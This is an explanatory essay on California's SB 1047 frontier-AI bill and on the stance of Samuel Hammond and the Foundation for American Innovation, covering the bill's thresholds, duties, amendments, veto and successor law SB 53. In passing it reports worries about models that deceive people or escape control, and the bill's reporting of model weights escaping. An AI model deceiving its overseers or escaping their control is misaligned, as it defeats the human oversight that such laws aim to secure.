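# Samuel Hammond and the Foundation for American Innovation on California's SB 1047

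## SB 1047, Samuel Hammond and the Foundation for American Innovation

Samuel Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank. In May 2024, he published a set of theses that favor safety testing and disclosure for very large AI training runs. He also told states to avoid a patchwork of AI safety rules, in which a company operating nationwide must comply with different laws in each state. California's SB 1047 would have written such testing and disclosure requirements into state law, but there is no known public statement in which Hammond names the bill, so his view of it can only be inferred from his wider arguments.

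State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat representing San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Wiener wanted companies to take precautions against catastrophe before training such models and again before releasing them. He had proposed the idea in September 2023 with SB 294, a bill that only stated an intention to legislate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. He introduced the full bill on 7 February 2024, and by June Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern had joined as coauthors.

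In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that bring it forward and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk; Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group; and Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the March text, lists them along with early opposition from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations.

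Other states were passing different kinds of AI laws at the time. Utah required generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are synthetic, and Colorado required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Rules like Colorado's are called use-based regulation because they apply to what an AI system is used for, regardless of its size. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) explains that SB 1047 focused mainly on how a company develops a model. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, and the industry argued that the state should regulate harmful uses rather than model development.

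### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 defined the models it covered by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the version that the Senate passed on 21 May 2024, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Wiener adapted this compute threshold from President Biden's executive order on AI.

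The performance clause mattered more than its place in the definition suggests. Training methods improve, so a later developer can match an older model with less compute. The clause would have covered such a model even if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. Because the performance standard was fixed at 2024 levels, a model that was ordinary a few years later could still have met it.

The amendments of 5 June added the $100 million cost test to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) two weeks after the Senate vote, though many accounts treat the test as part of the bill from the start. The amendments also deleted the performance clause. From then on, the bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average market prices for cloud computing. Once the price of computing fell below one dollar per 10^18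 operations, a model just over the compute threshold would have cost too little to be covered. The objection that SB 1047 would eventually reach small companies therefore had a firmer basis in the May text than in the July text. Even in June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist."

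The purpose of all this was to prevent "critical harms", and the Senate's version listed four:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts autonomously in a way that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it;
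- other grave threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of these harms and the harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. Help that an attacker could get just as easily from a search engine would therefore not have counted, but a capability that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to draw it out would have. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates the $500 million threshold for massive harm as somewhat too low, though not a terrible choice.

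### What a developer had to do

Under the Senate's version of the bill, a developer had to consider before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to one, allowing a margin for safety and for later modification. If it could, the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption" and was exempt from most of the other duties, as Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* sets out. A model could qualify by comparison if it would have no greater general capability than an existing model that was either plainly harmless or already exempt, and would score lower on the relevant benchmarks. A company trying to build the most capable model in the world could hardly pass that test, and presumably was not meant to. A developer that mistakenly claimed the exemption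 in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the remaining duties.

The main duty of a developer without an exemption was to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing critical harms. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, send a copy to the state, review it every year and report changes within ten business days.

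In the protocol, the developer had to specify in advance which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, with enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. The tests had to account for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) and other changes users might make after release. The developer had to run the tests once training ended. If the results ruled out a hazardous capability, the model could still qualify for the exemption. Otherwise, the developer had to add safeguards before release and could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer that saw such a risk beforehand could not start training.

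The developer also had to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, against accidental release and theft, including theft by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The Senate's wording extended a shutdown to all copies and derivatives of a model on computers in the possession of "a person", without saying which person. This alarmed people who work with open models, whose weights anyone can download, because the original developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The June amendments limited the duty to computers that the developer or a cluster operator controls.

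Derivatives raised a related problem. In the Senate's version, a modified copy of a model remained a derivative no matter how much further training someone else gave it, and the original developer's protocol had to address the risk that derivatives would acquire hazardous capabilities. On 5 June, the Legislature amended the bill so that a model fine-tuned with more than a quarter of the original training compute no longer counted as a derivative.

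Once a model was released, its developer had to report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on it, and behavior that no user had requested and that materially raised the risk of a hazardous capability being used. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. Claims to the exemption were also made under penalty of perjury. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate faced personal prosecution, in addition to anything the company might have to pay.

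In June, the Assembly committee's staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous", reasoning that they broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. The staff were judging a redraft that included the $100 million test and from which the committee was removing the limited duty exemption entirely, so their judgment does not apply straightforwardly to the text that the Senate had approved a month before.

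### Who would have enforced it

The Senate's version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology to receive the certificates and incident reports, issue safety guidance, accredit outside auditors and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The division could also have charged fees to cover its costs. Later amendments dropped the division and moved oversight to the Attorney General.

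The bill required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included the best practices of companies with comparable models as well as documents from the division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The largest labs' practices could therefore have become obligations for anyone trying to catch up with them. Economists use the term regulatory capture for the general danger that rules end up serving established companies, for example by keeping rivals out. Some other provisions favored competition, including published prices for commercial access to covered models, a ban on anticompetitive terms, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to widen access for researchers and startups.

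Only the Attorney General could sue for violations. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. A court could also award damages or order the shutdown or deletion of a model and its weights, but only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent. The bill protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General from retaliation.

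The bill also applied to data centers. It required operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask about their business purpose, and keep records for seven years. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

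### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. Accounts of the Assembly vote on 28 August differ by one vote, but the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records 48 ayes and 16 noes. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill, and seven Democrats voted against it. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 on 29 August, the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten rounds of amendment between March and August, half of them after the first Senate vote, so readers need the date of a comment on SB 1047 to know which version it addresses.

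### Hammond and FAI

Hammond was FAI's senior economist in 2024 and has since become its chief economist. He previously worked on social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he often wrote about child benefits and the welfare state. His newsletter, *Second Best*, covers AI, economics and governments' capacity to adapt, and he published his theses on AI there. The title echoes the economic theory of the second best, which holds that when one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting all the others may not produce the best available result.

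FAI is a right-of-center nonprofit that works on technology policy. It began in 2014 as the Lincoln Network, which tried to connect Silicon Valley with conservative and libertarian politics, and took its present name in 2023. A page by opponents of SB 1047 quotes FAI against the bill. The quotation is evidence of the views of the organization, or of whichever colleague supplied it, but it is only weak evidence of Hammond's views because FAI's fellows publish under their own names.

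His warning about a state patchwork doesn't settle the question by itself either. The usual remedy for a patchwork is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Someone could want that and still support a state bill for as long as Congress did nothing. Wiener held roughly this position. According to Kohler, he said he would welcome strong federal legislation to preempt his own bill.

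## Hammond's 2024 theses on overseeing AI labs

Hammond published *Ninety-five theses on AI* in his newsletter in May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Senate. He sorted the theses, most of them one sentence long, into ten groups. The first group is headed "Oversight of AGI labs is prudent", and the second "Most proposed 'AI regulations' are ill-conceived or premature". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at least as well as a human at any task. A reader could cite the list for or against SB 1047, because the bill was a proposed AI regulation that would have brought oversight to AGI labs.

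The list gives little argument for its theses. Much of the reasoning behind them appears in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (Hammond, 2023), in which Hammond assessed President Biden's executive order on AI for a House subcommittee five months earlier. Wiener took SB 1047's compute threshold from that order, so the testimony is the nearest thing to a comment by Hammond on how the bill would work.

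### The case for oversight

Hammond's first thesis is that close monitoring of frontier models serves the national interest. His second is that a person can doubt the usefulness of most AI regulation and still favor oversight of the frontier labs. In his testimony, he said he was worried about models that could help someone make biological agents or cyberweapons, or that could deceive people and escape their control. He supported the executive order's requirement that developers of the largest models red-team their systems, which means attacking them to find dangerous behavior. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Hammond conceded that this use of the act might be controversial but thought the security risks justified it.

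In the copy of the theses on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, Hammond proposed a compute threshold "as a temporary measure" for deciding which companies to oversee, and called it "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets". The threshold would apply to the few companies trying to build AGI and almost no one else. In December 2023, he told the subcommittee that no company had yet deployed a model above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and that none was likely to for at least a year.

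Hammond also acknowledged a weakness of compute thresholds, which is that dangerous capabilities do not necessarily track the amount of compute. The order itself set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no such lower threshold, so a small specialized biology model could have been covered by the order but not by the bill. In response to the general problem, Hammond said that the Secretary of Commerce could revise the technical conditions as needed.

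*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the same month as the theses, recommends compute as a first filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny. It warns that better algorithms gradually weaken the link between any fixed threshold and the level of risk. The objection had become more serious by February 2025, when *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that recent events had undermined a central assumption of nearly every major AI regulation, that capability comes mainly from ever larger runs of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Hammond had partly anticipated this change elsewhere in the theses, where he predicted that surpassing human reasoning would take other methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that those methods would also benefit from scale. His word "temporary" matters because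 a regularly revised threshold can survive such a change much better than one fixed in a statute.

In his fourth thesis, Hammond responded to the industry's preference for use-based regulation. He argued that regulating by "use" or "risk" often reaches much further than regulating a particular technology, though it may sound friendlier to markets. A rule about uses applies to every bank, clinic and school that adopts AI, while a rule about very large training runs applies only to the developer. His example was the EU's AI Act, which he had described to Congress as imposing blanket requirements on Europe's entire AI sector.

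Hammond's argument is stronger than his example, the EU act. The act sorts uses by risk and places its heaviest duties on some of them, so "blanket" overstates it. It also has a compute threshold for general-purpose models, so it combines the two approaches. A rule's burden also depends on how much it requires of each company, not only on how many companies it covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later proposed regulating the developer as a whole, based on a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research or compute. Some of the dangers it considered, such as insiders sabotaging safety systems, are not properties of any model. Hammond's phrase "oversight of the frontier labs" could describe either this approach or a rule about models, though he did not develop the distinction.

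### What testing would cost

The first group ends with Hammond's claim that requiring safety tests and disclosures for training runs above $100 million is neither regulatory capture nor "a meaningful barrier to entry relative to the cost of compute."

Hammond gave no figures, so the compliance costs in this example are assumptions. Suppose a developer employs eight specialists for a year at $500,000 each ($4 million in total), spends 1 percent of the cost of the training run on computing for the tests, and pays $1 million to outside evaluators and lawyers. For a $100 million run, compliance would cost $6 million, or 6 percent of the cost of the run. For a $1 billion run, only the computing for the tests would cost more, rising to $10 million, so the total would be $15 million, or 1.5 percent. The developer of the $100 million model would need 36 specialists before compliance cost a fifth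 as much as the run. A company that can raise $100 million for computing can probably raise $106 million, so Hammond's claim holds up well under these assumptions.

It depends heavily on the $100 million floor, and the bill before the Senate that month did not have one. A later developer might have matched a 2024 frontier model with a $10 million run, and the performance clause would still have brought that model under the bill. The same staff and outside help would then have cost $5 million and computing another $100,000, together 51 percent of the cost of the run. The California Legislature fixed this problem in its amendments of 5 June.

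Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and answered the theses one by one that month, agreed with Hammond about the cost. He accepted that a regulator could in theory raise the requirements until they cost tens of millions of dollars, but he thought it strange to treat that as the default. He thought developers should worry instead about failing the test. That is a better objection than the cost of compliance, because a developer that fails may have to hold back a model it has already paid for. SB 1047 would also have added penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one on a $100 million model, if the training run accounted for all of the model's development costs apart from labor.

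Other opponents of the bill warned of regulatory capture, and low costs alone do not refute that charge. Hammond's thesis covers only tests and disclosures, not the bill's requirement that developers follow other companies' best practices.

### The case for restraint

The second group of theses is mostly about timing. Hammond wanted governments to keep their discretion while events were moving fast. He thought it unwise to write comprehensive statutes at a technological inflection point because "the basic ontology of what is being regulated is in flux." Lawmakers have to define a model, a developer and a modified copy before they can impose duties, and the definitions may be wrong within a year. SB 1047 illustrates the problem fairly well. Fifteen days after the Senate vote, the Legislature rewrote the bill's definitions of a covered model and a derivative.

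Hammond wrote that the best policy probably combines targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors. He thought existing laws did more than prospective AI laws to keep businesses from adopting AI, and that deregulation would help mainly by letting markets and governments adapt faster.

One of his less familiar arguments for deregulation is that legislators write laws expecting imperfect enforcement. If the police catch one speeding driver in a hundred, the legislature may set a low limit and a high fine, and most people can live with the result. An AI system that catches every speeding driver makes the same law far harsher without any change to its text. Hammond expected this across the whole body of law as AI made monitoring cheap, unless governments also loosened the rules.

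In a later group of theses, Hammond also objected to the Biden administration's directive on federal agencies' use of AI, arguing that extra layers of process and oversight increased the risk of "systemic government failure". He thought an agency that adopted AI too slowly would be overwhelmed by people who adopted it sooner. In his testimony, he gave the example of AI agents that file and appeal public records requests faster than officials can answer them.

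The last thesis in the second group bears most directly on SB 1047. Hammond wrote that states should concentrate on modernizing their public sectors and on regulatory sandboxes, programs that let companies try out products under relaxed rules, and should avoid "an incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations." This seems to leave little room for SB 1047, which was the most prominent state AI safety bill in May 2024. A defender of the bill could argue that one state using the federal order's own compute threshold does not create an "incompatible" patchwork, but Hammond also wanted states to put their effort elsewhere.

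The claim about cost is also weaker if states pass a patchwork of laws. If ten states each required their own version of the $6 million of work in the example above, a developer would spend $60 million to release a $100 million model. That is an extreme case, since states could accept the same tests and documents, but it shows how someone could consider testing cheap and still oppose state testing laws.

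### Open-source models

Hammond titled his fourth group of theses "Open source is mostly a red herring." He expected the most capable closed models to pull further ahead of open ones, and he thought no major open model had been dangerous so far. He believed restrictions on open models could do harm because they would also slow the spread of AI used for defense. He also thought it would be pointless to try to restrict capabilities that are already cheap or widely available.

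However, Hammond did not think every model should be open. He predicted that frontier models would reach capabilities that even many open-source advocates would consider too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz doubted this and expected many of them to keep supporting open release until a catastrophe happened. He also rejected Hammond's view that the dispute was mostly about Meta, then the leading American company releasing powerful open-weight models, and said the advocates had real philosophical convictions.

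SB 1047 did not ban open models. Hammond's theses suggest that he would have disliked the Senate version's rules on derivatives and shutdowns for models of ordinary capability. He might have liked the bill's approach for a future model that crossed one of his danger thresholds, but the theses offer less evidence about that.

### The theses and the bill compared

The last column of the table is inference throughout, because Hammond did not mention the bill in the theses.

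| Feature | Hammond's theses | SB 1047 as the Senate passed it | Inferred relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Compute, as a temporary measure; runs above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, or equivalent performance | Match on compute, conflict on the performance clause |
| Testing | Safety tests for the largest models | Tests set out in advance, and no release while an unreasonable risk remained | Match on tests; the power to stop a model goes further |
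| Disclosure | Disclosures by frontier labs | Protocols, annual certificates and incident reports to the state | Match on content, probable conflict on who receives it |
| Liability | No position in the theses on oversight and regulation | Civil penalties, and perjury for false certificates | Unknown |
| State authority | States should avoid a patchwork | A new state division and enforcement by the Attorney General | Conflict |

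Later changes to the bill brought the threshold closer to what Hammond wanted. In the summer, the California Assembly privacy committee proposed amendments that would have let the Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The August amendments gave this power to the state's Government Operations Agency instead, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Both versions included a power of revision like the one Hammond had praised in the executive order, except that a state agency would have held it.

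The theses do not settle how much the public should learn. An early version of *SB 1047* would have required the division to publish summaries of findings from developers' annual reports. Hammond based his case on national security, which is at least as much a reason to report to a federal agency that can handle secrets as it is to publish. OpenAI similarly argued against the bill, saying that its focus on national security risks made it better suited to federal action.

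Hammond wrote that the most robust forms of AI governance would involve infrastructure and hardware. The executive order would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models, which he called "an embryonic form of 'KYC for compute'", after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. He accepted the idea but urged Congress to keep the reports from becoming cumbersome and to resist mission creep. SB 1047's duties for data centers probably fit this warning too, because they extended the checks to any customer, foreign or domestic, buying enough computing to train a covered model.

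Overall, the theses fit what SB 1047 asked of developers better than they fit California's doing the asking.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz agreed with 71 of the 95 theses, disagreed with 23 and was undecided on one. He mostly agreed that it was "first best" for states to stay out of regulating AI, and firmly so for its everyday uses. But he saw a strong second-best argument for a bill like SB 1047, because he thought someone had to act and Congress, as it then was, would not. He also thought a California law could serve as a template for a federal one. His biggest practical worry was that California might refuse to step aside when the time came.

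Mowshowitz's reply accepts Hammond's ranking but disputes which options were available. The patchwork argument favors a federal law over a state law, but it is much weaker when the alternative to a state law is nothing, and anyone who thinks the case for oversight is strong then has to decide how long to wait. Hammond knew he was asking a lot of Congress, since he wrote that it would need a legislative productivity "not seen since FDR". In the meantime, federal oversight rested on an executive order that Donald Trump had pledged to repeal, as Mowshowitz noted in the same reply. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

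### Federal law since then

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law of this kind. Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before it: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which goes well beyond the testing and disclosure that Hammond endorsed in 2024.

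The FRONTIER Act is closer to his design. In the version analyzed in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, a developer takes on transparency and incident-reporting duties the day it crosses a compute threshold, regardless of revenue. An earlier federal draft relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded lab with no products to sell could have trained frontier models without having any duties under the bill. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a 2026 draft under which large developers would write and publish their own safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Ten days of fines at that maximum would equal SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation on a $100 million model.

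California, meanwhile, has passed a narrower law, SB 53. According to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), it requires large developers to publish risk assessments before deploying new frontier models and generally to report safety incidents to the state within fifteen days. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so even if Congress passed one, states could still create the patchwork of rules Hammond warned against.

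## What Hammond and FAI said about the bill, its amendments and the veto

FAI criticized SB 1047 in a blog post, *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far*, on 29 May 2024, eight days after the Senate passed the bill. The post is about the Senate's version, before any of that summer's amendments. In the last paragraph, FAI wrote that the bill wraps "ostensibly reasonable measures within a chillingly vague enforcement regime" and puts American leadership in AI at risk.

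*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, lists FAI among the bill's opponents and quotes that sentence without its opening clause. In that clause, FAI allowed that there might be "a kernel of a good policy" in the bill. Earlier in the post, FAI had conceded more, writing that the bill "would be perfectly sensible" if it did nothing except require safety testing and reporting for the largest models and the gravest risks.

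FAI judged that the bill's faults outweighed its merits, and it wanted Congress to enact whatever parts were worth keeping. It also expected the Assembly to amend the bill heavily. The post therefore amounts to opposition to the May text, but FAI offered it as commentary and did not ask legislators to vote the bill down.

It isn't clear who at FAI wrote it. The concession about testing closely resembles Hammond's thesis on training runs above $100 million, and the preference for Congress fits his warning about a patchwork of state laws, but colleagues at a think tank often share arguments.

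### FAI's objections to the Senate's version

FAI accepted the compute threshold. It noted that 10^26 operations was at least ten times more than any deployed model had used, and that a training run of that size cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It first objected to the performance clause, which could cover a model of "similar general capability" even if it scored worse on a given benchmark. Regulators would have decided what "similar" meant, so the bill could have covered a startup whose model was far below the threshold. FAI wanted the Legislature to strike that language.

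The second objection was that only closed models could comply with the shutdown duty. Built-in safeguards would not have helped an open model if users could remove them with further training.

FAI also thought the limited duty exemption came too early, because a developer can't always know before training a model what it will be able to do. It wanted the duties before training to cover only cybersecurity and operations, and any safety certificate to be due before release. It feared that the Frontier Model Division would otherwise become a bottleneck for research. The criticism of the exemption's timing was only partly fair, because a developer could also train a model without the exemption and claim it after testing.

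FAI's objection to liability was more fundamental, and redrafting the bill could not easily resolve it. FAI thought that a person who misuses a general-purpose tool should be blamed for the damage. Its example was MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who used a personal computer to knock Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline in 2000. Estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, depending on whether they include indirect losses, yet nobody would have prosecuted Microsoft. FAI argued that, likewise, if a hacker fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3 to write malicious code, the hacker would be at fault, not Meta.

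The MafiaBoy case shows that a cyberattack can cause more than $500 million in damage without being a catastrophe, but it is a weaker example of what the bill would have punished. The bill's cyberattack clause covered critical infrastructure, which a shopping site probably is not, and MafiaBoy's simple attack needed no help from an AI model. Llama 3 was also well below the compute threshold, by FAI's own account of the models then deployed.

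FAI's better example was a computer vision model that describes a room to a blind person but could also help a drone find its target. A developer can't remove the dangerous ability without removing the useful one. FAI concluded that developers cannot prevent every misuse in advance, but it did not rule out restricting which capabilities they may release, whether in open or closed models.

FAI had two smaller complaints about money. It disliked paying for the new division through fees on AI companies, because it thought agencies funded by the companies they regulate are more prone to regulatory capture. It also opposed making cloud providers publish uniform prices, since the price of computing varies with demand. It praised the whistleblower protections without reservation and called them "sorely needed".

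Jon Askonas, a senior fellow at FAI, made the open-source argument under his own name. The Chamber of Progress quotes him as saying that developers of open models would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model" and depend on regulators to decide which harms were unreasonable. Its page gives no date or source for the remark. The remark best fits the Senate's version of the bill, under which the original developer stayed responsible no matter how much further training someone else did.

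### Hammond's own statements

Hammond discussed SB 1047 in public at least once, on 3 October 2024, four days after the veto. He was a guest on an hour-long episode of FAI's podcast The Dynamist, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024). Ball, the other guest, was a critic of the bill and a non-resident fellow at FAI. The episode's description includes questions about the factions in the dispute and what the veto would mean for the following year, but it quotes neither guest, so it doesn't show which side Hammond took. There is no known written statement by Hammond that names the bill.

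The Dynamist podcast had already covered SB 1047 on the day of the Senate vote, in *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball* (2024). Both guests opposed the bill, though FAI's episode description also directed listeners to a counterargument by Mowshowitz. Hammond was not on that episode.

He also gave a long interview to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, one week after the August amendments. The topic list for the interview, *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating* (2024), includes about five minutes on compute thresholds in regulation. That segment may not be about SB 1047, because its heading doesn't mention a bill and other regulation also used compute thresholds.

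### The June and August amendments

Within a week of the post, the Legislature addressed FAI's first objection by replacing the performance clause with the $100 million cost test. The bill no longer covered models that cost less than that to train, however capable they were. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz called this change "The Big Flip" and thought it severely weakened the bill, but he welcomed some of the other amendments as good clarifications.

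Wiener announced a second round of amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin said in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the changes came out of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill.

The August amendments replaced the Frontier Model Division with a nine-member board that had a smaller role. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the governor and both houses of the Legislature would have appointed its members, who had to include people from the open-source community, industry and AI safety, as well as experts on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The board's guidance on preventing risks was not binding, which also eased the worry that the largest labs' practices would bind their smaller rivals.

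The amendments also removed the perjury clause. Wiener's press release, quoted in *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that civil penalties replaced all of the bill's criminal penalties. The Legislature narrowed the civil penalties too, so that for most violations the Attorney General could seek them only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

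The legal standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Reasonable assurance meant that a developer's plan gave enough confidence that a bad outcome wouldn't happen. Under the new standard, developers had to act as a careful developer would in the same position, a test American courts commonly use for negligence. A company that had tested its model thoroughly and added sensible safeguards would have had a good defense even if someone later used the model to cause a disaster.

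Under the last major change, a company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result. The fine-tuning also had to pass a compute threshold, initially 3×10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz's guide, though many accounts give only the dollar figure. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that much computing would cost $30 million, so the $10 million test would have mattered only once the price fell below about 33 cents.

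The August rule favored developers of very large open models more than the June rule had. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the June threshold, a quarter of the original compute, would have been 2.5×10^26 operations, more than eight times the August threshold.

### Which objections the final text answered

The table compares FAI's main objections with the text that reached Newsom.

| FAI's objection in May | Final text | Answered? |
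|---|---|---|
| The performance clause could cover small companies | Clause deleted; training had to cost more than $100 million | Yes |
| The shutdown duty would rule out open models | Duty limited to copies the developer controls | Yes |
| The Frontier Model Division would slow research | Division removed | Yes |
| Developers must vouch for safety before training | Exemption removed, but a safety protocol still due before training | Mostly |
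| Developers answer for modified copies | Responsibility passes to the fine-tuner above the new thresholds | Partly |
| Developers answer for other people's misuse | Reasonable care, with narrower penalties | Partly |
| $500 million is a low bar for a cyberattack | Figure kept | No |
| Congress should act instead | Still a state law | No |

The changes met most of FAI's practical complaints but not its objection in principle. A hacker can strip the safeguards from an open model for far less than $10 million. In a case like FAI's Llama 3 example, but with a model large enough to be covered, the original developer would therefore still have had to take reasonable care against that kind of misuse. Askonas's complaint about adversarial retraining still applied for the same reason, although the liability was no longer "indefinite".

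Whether this should have been enough for FAI depends on how heavily it weighed the last row of the table, because no state amendment could have turned the bill into a federal law. Ball still did not support the bill. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he accepted that it would be among the lightest ways to reduce the dangers its supporters foresaw, but he did not believe those dangers had been shown to exist. No source shows whether the amendments changed Hammond's view.

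### Newsom's veto

Newsom's reasons for the veto had little to do with the details FAI had criticized. In his veto message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he called the bill "well-intentioned" but faulted it for ignoring "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

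In the passages Mowshowitz reprinted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom also warned that the bill, by targeting only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so.

FAI and Newsom had nearly opposite complaints about the bill's scope. FAI wanted it to cover only the largest models, and Newsom criticized it for covering only those. They were closer on misuse, since FAI had also written that the danger of a general-purpose model depends on its use and context.

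Newsom's main argument also conflicts with Hammond's thesis on use-based regulation. Hammond's argument is stronger for the harms SB 1047 addressed. The same model can draft an email and help with a weapon, so the developer has to deal with its ability to help with weapons, whatever most customers use it for. Mowshowitz made a similar point in his comments on the veto, arguing that if a lab develops a system unsafely, the state has no way to enforce limits on what people then do with it. Newsom's approach makes more sense for harms that Wiener's bill didn't address, such as discrimination in hiring, where the danger lies in how an employer uses the system.

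Newsom's point about small models is harder to dismiss, and Hammond had admitted the same weakness in his testimony to Congress. But Hammond wanted officials to revise the thresholds over time, while Newsom wanted a different kind of law.

Newsom and Hammond also differed on what states should do. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. Hammond's clearest reason to oppose a state bill was the danger of a patchwork of state laws, but Newsom did not base his veto on that. These differences don't show what Hammond thought of the veto, since he could have rejected Newsom's reasoning and still been glad that California had no such law.

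Wiener responded that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and the founder of the startup World Labs, to propose new guardrails. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Li was not a neutral choice because she had publicly opposed SB 1047.

### SB 53 and FAI's earlier objections

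The experts' work contributed to SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener wrote next and Newsom signed in September 2025. The California Assembly privacy committee wrote in its July 2025 analysis that its amendments followed the group's recommendations. One of them would have required large developers to have outside auditors check every year whether they were following their own safety protocols. The committee delayed that requirement until 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left it out.

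SB 53 defines frontier models by the same 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and adds duties for developers with large revenues. Newsom therefore signed a law based on model size a year after criticizing SB 1047 for the same thing. The two bills differ mostly in what they require. SB 53 makes the largest labs disclose their safety protocols and keep to them, but unlike SB 1047, it has no shutdown duty and does not require developers to take reasonable care against other people's misuse. In the Equity podcast episode *California just drew the blueprint for AI safety regulation with SB 53*, Adam Billen of Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, discussed why the new bill passed and the old one failed.

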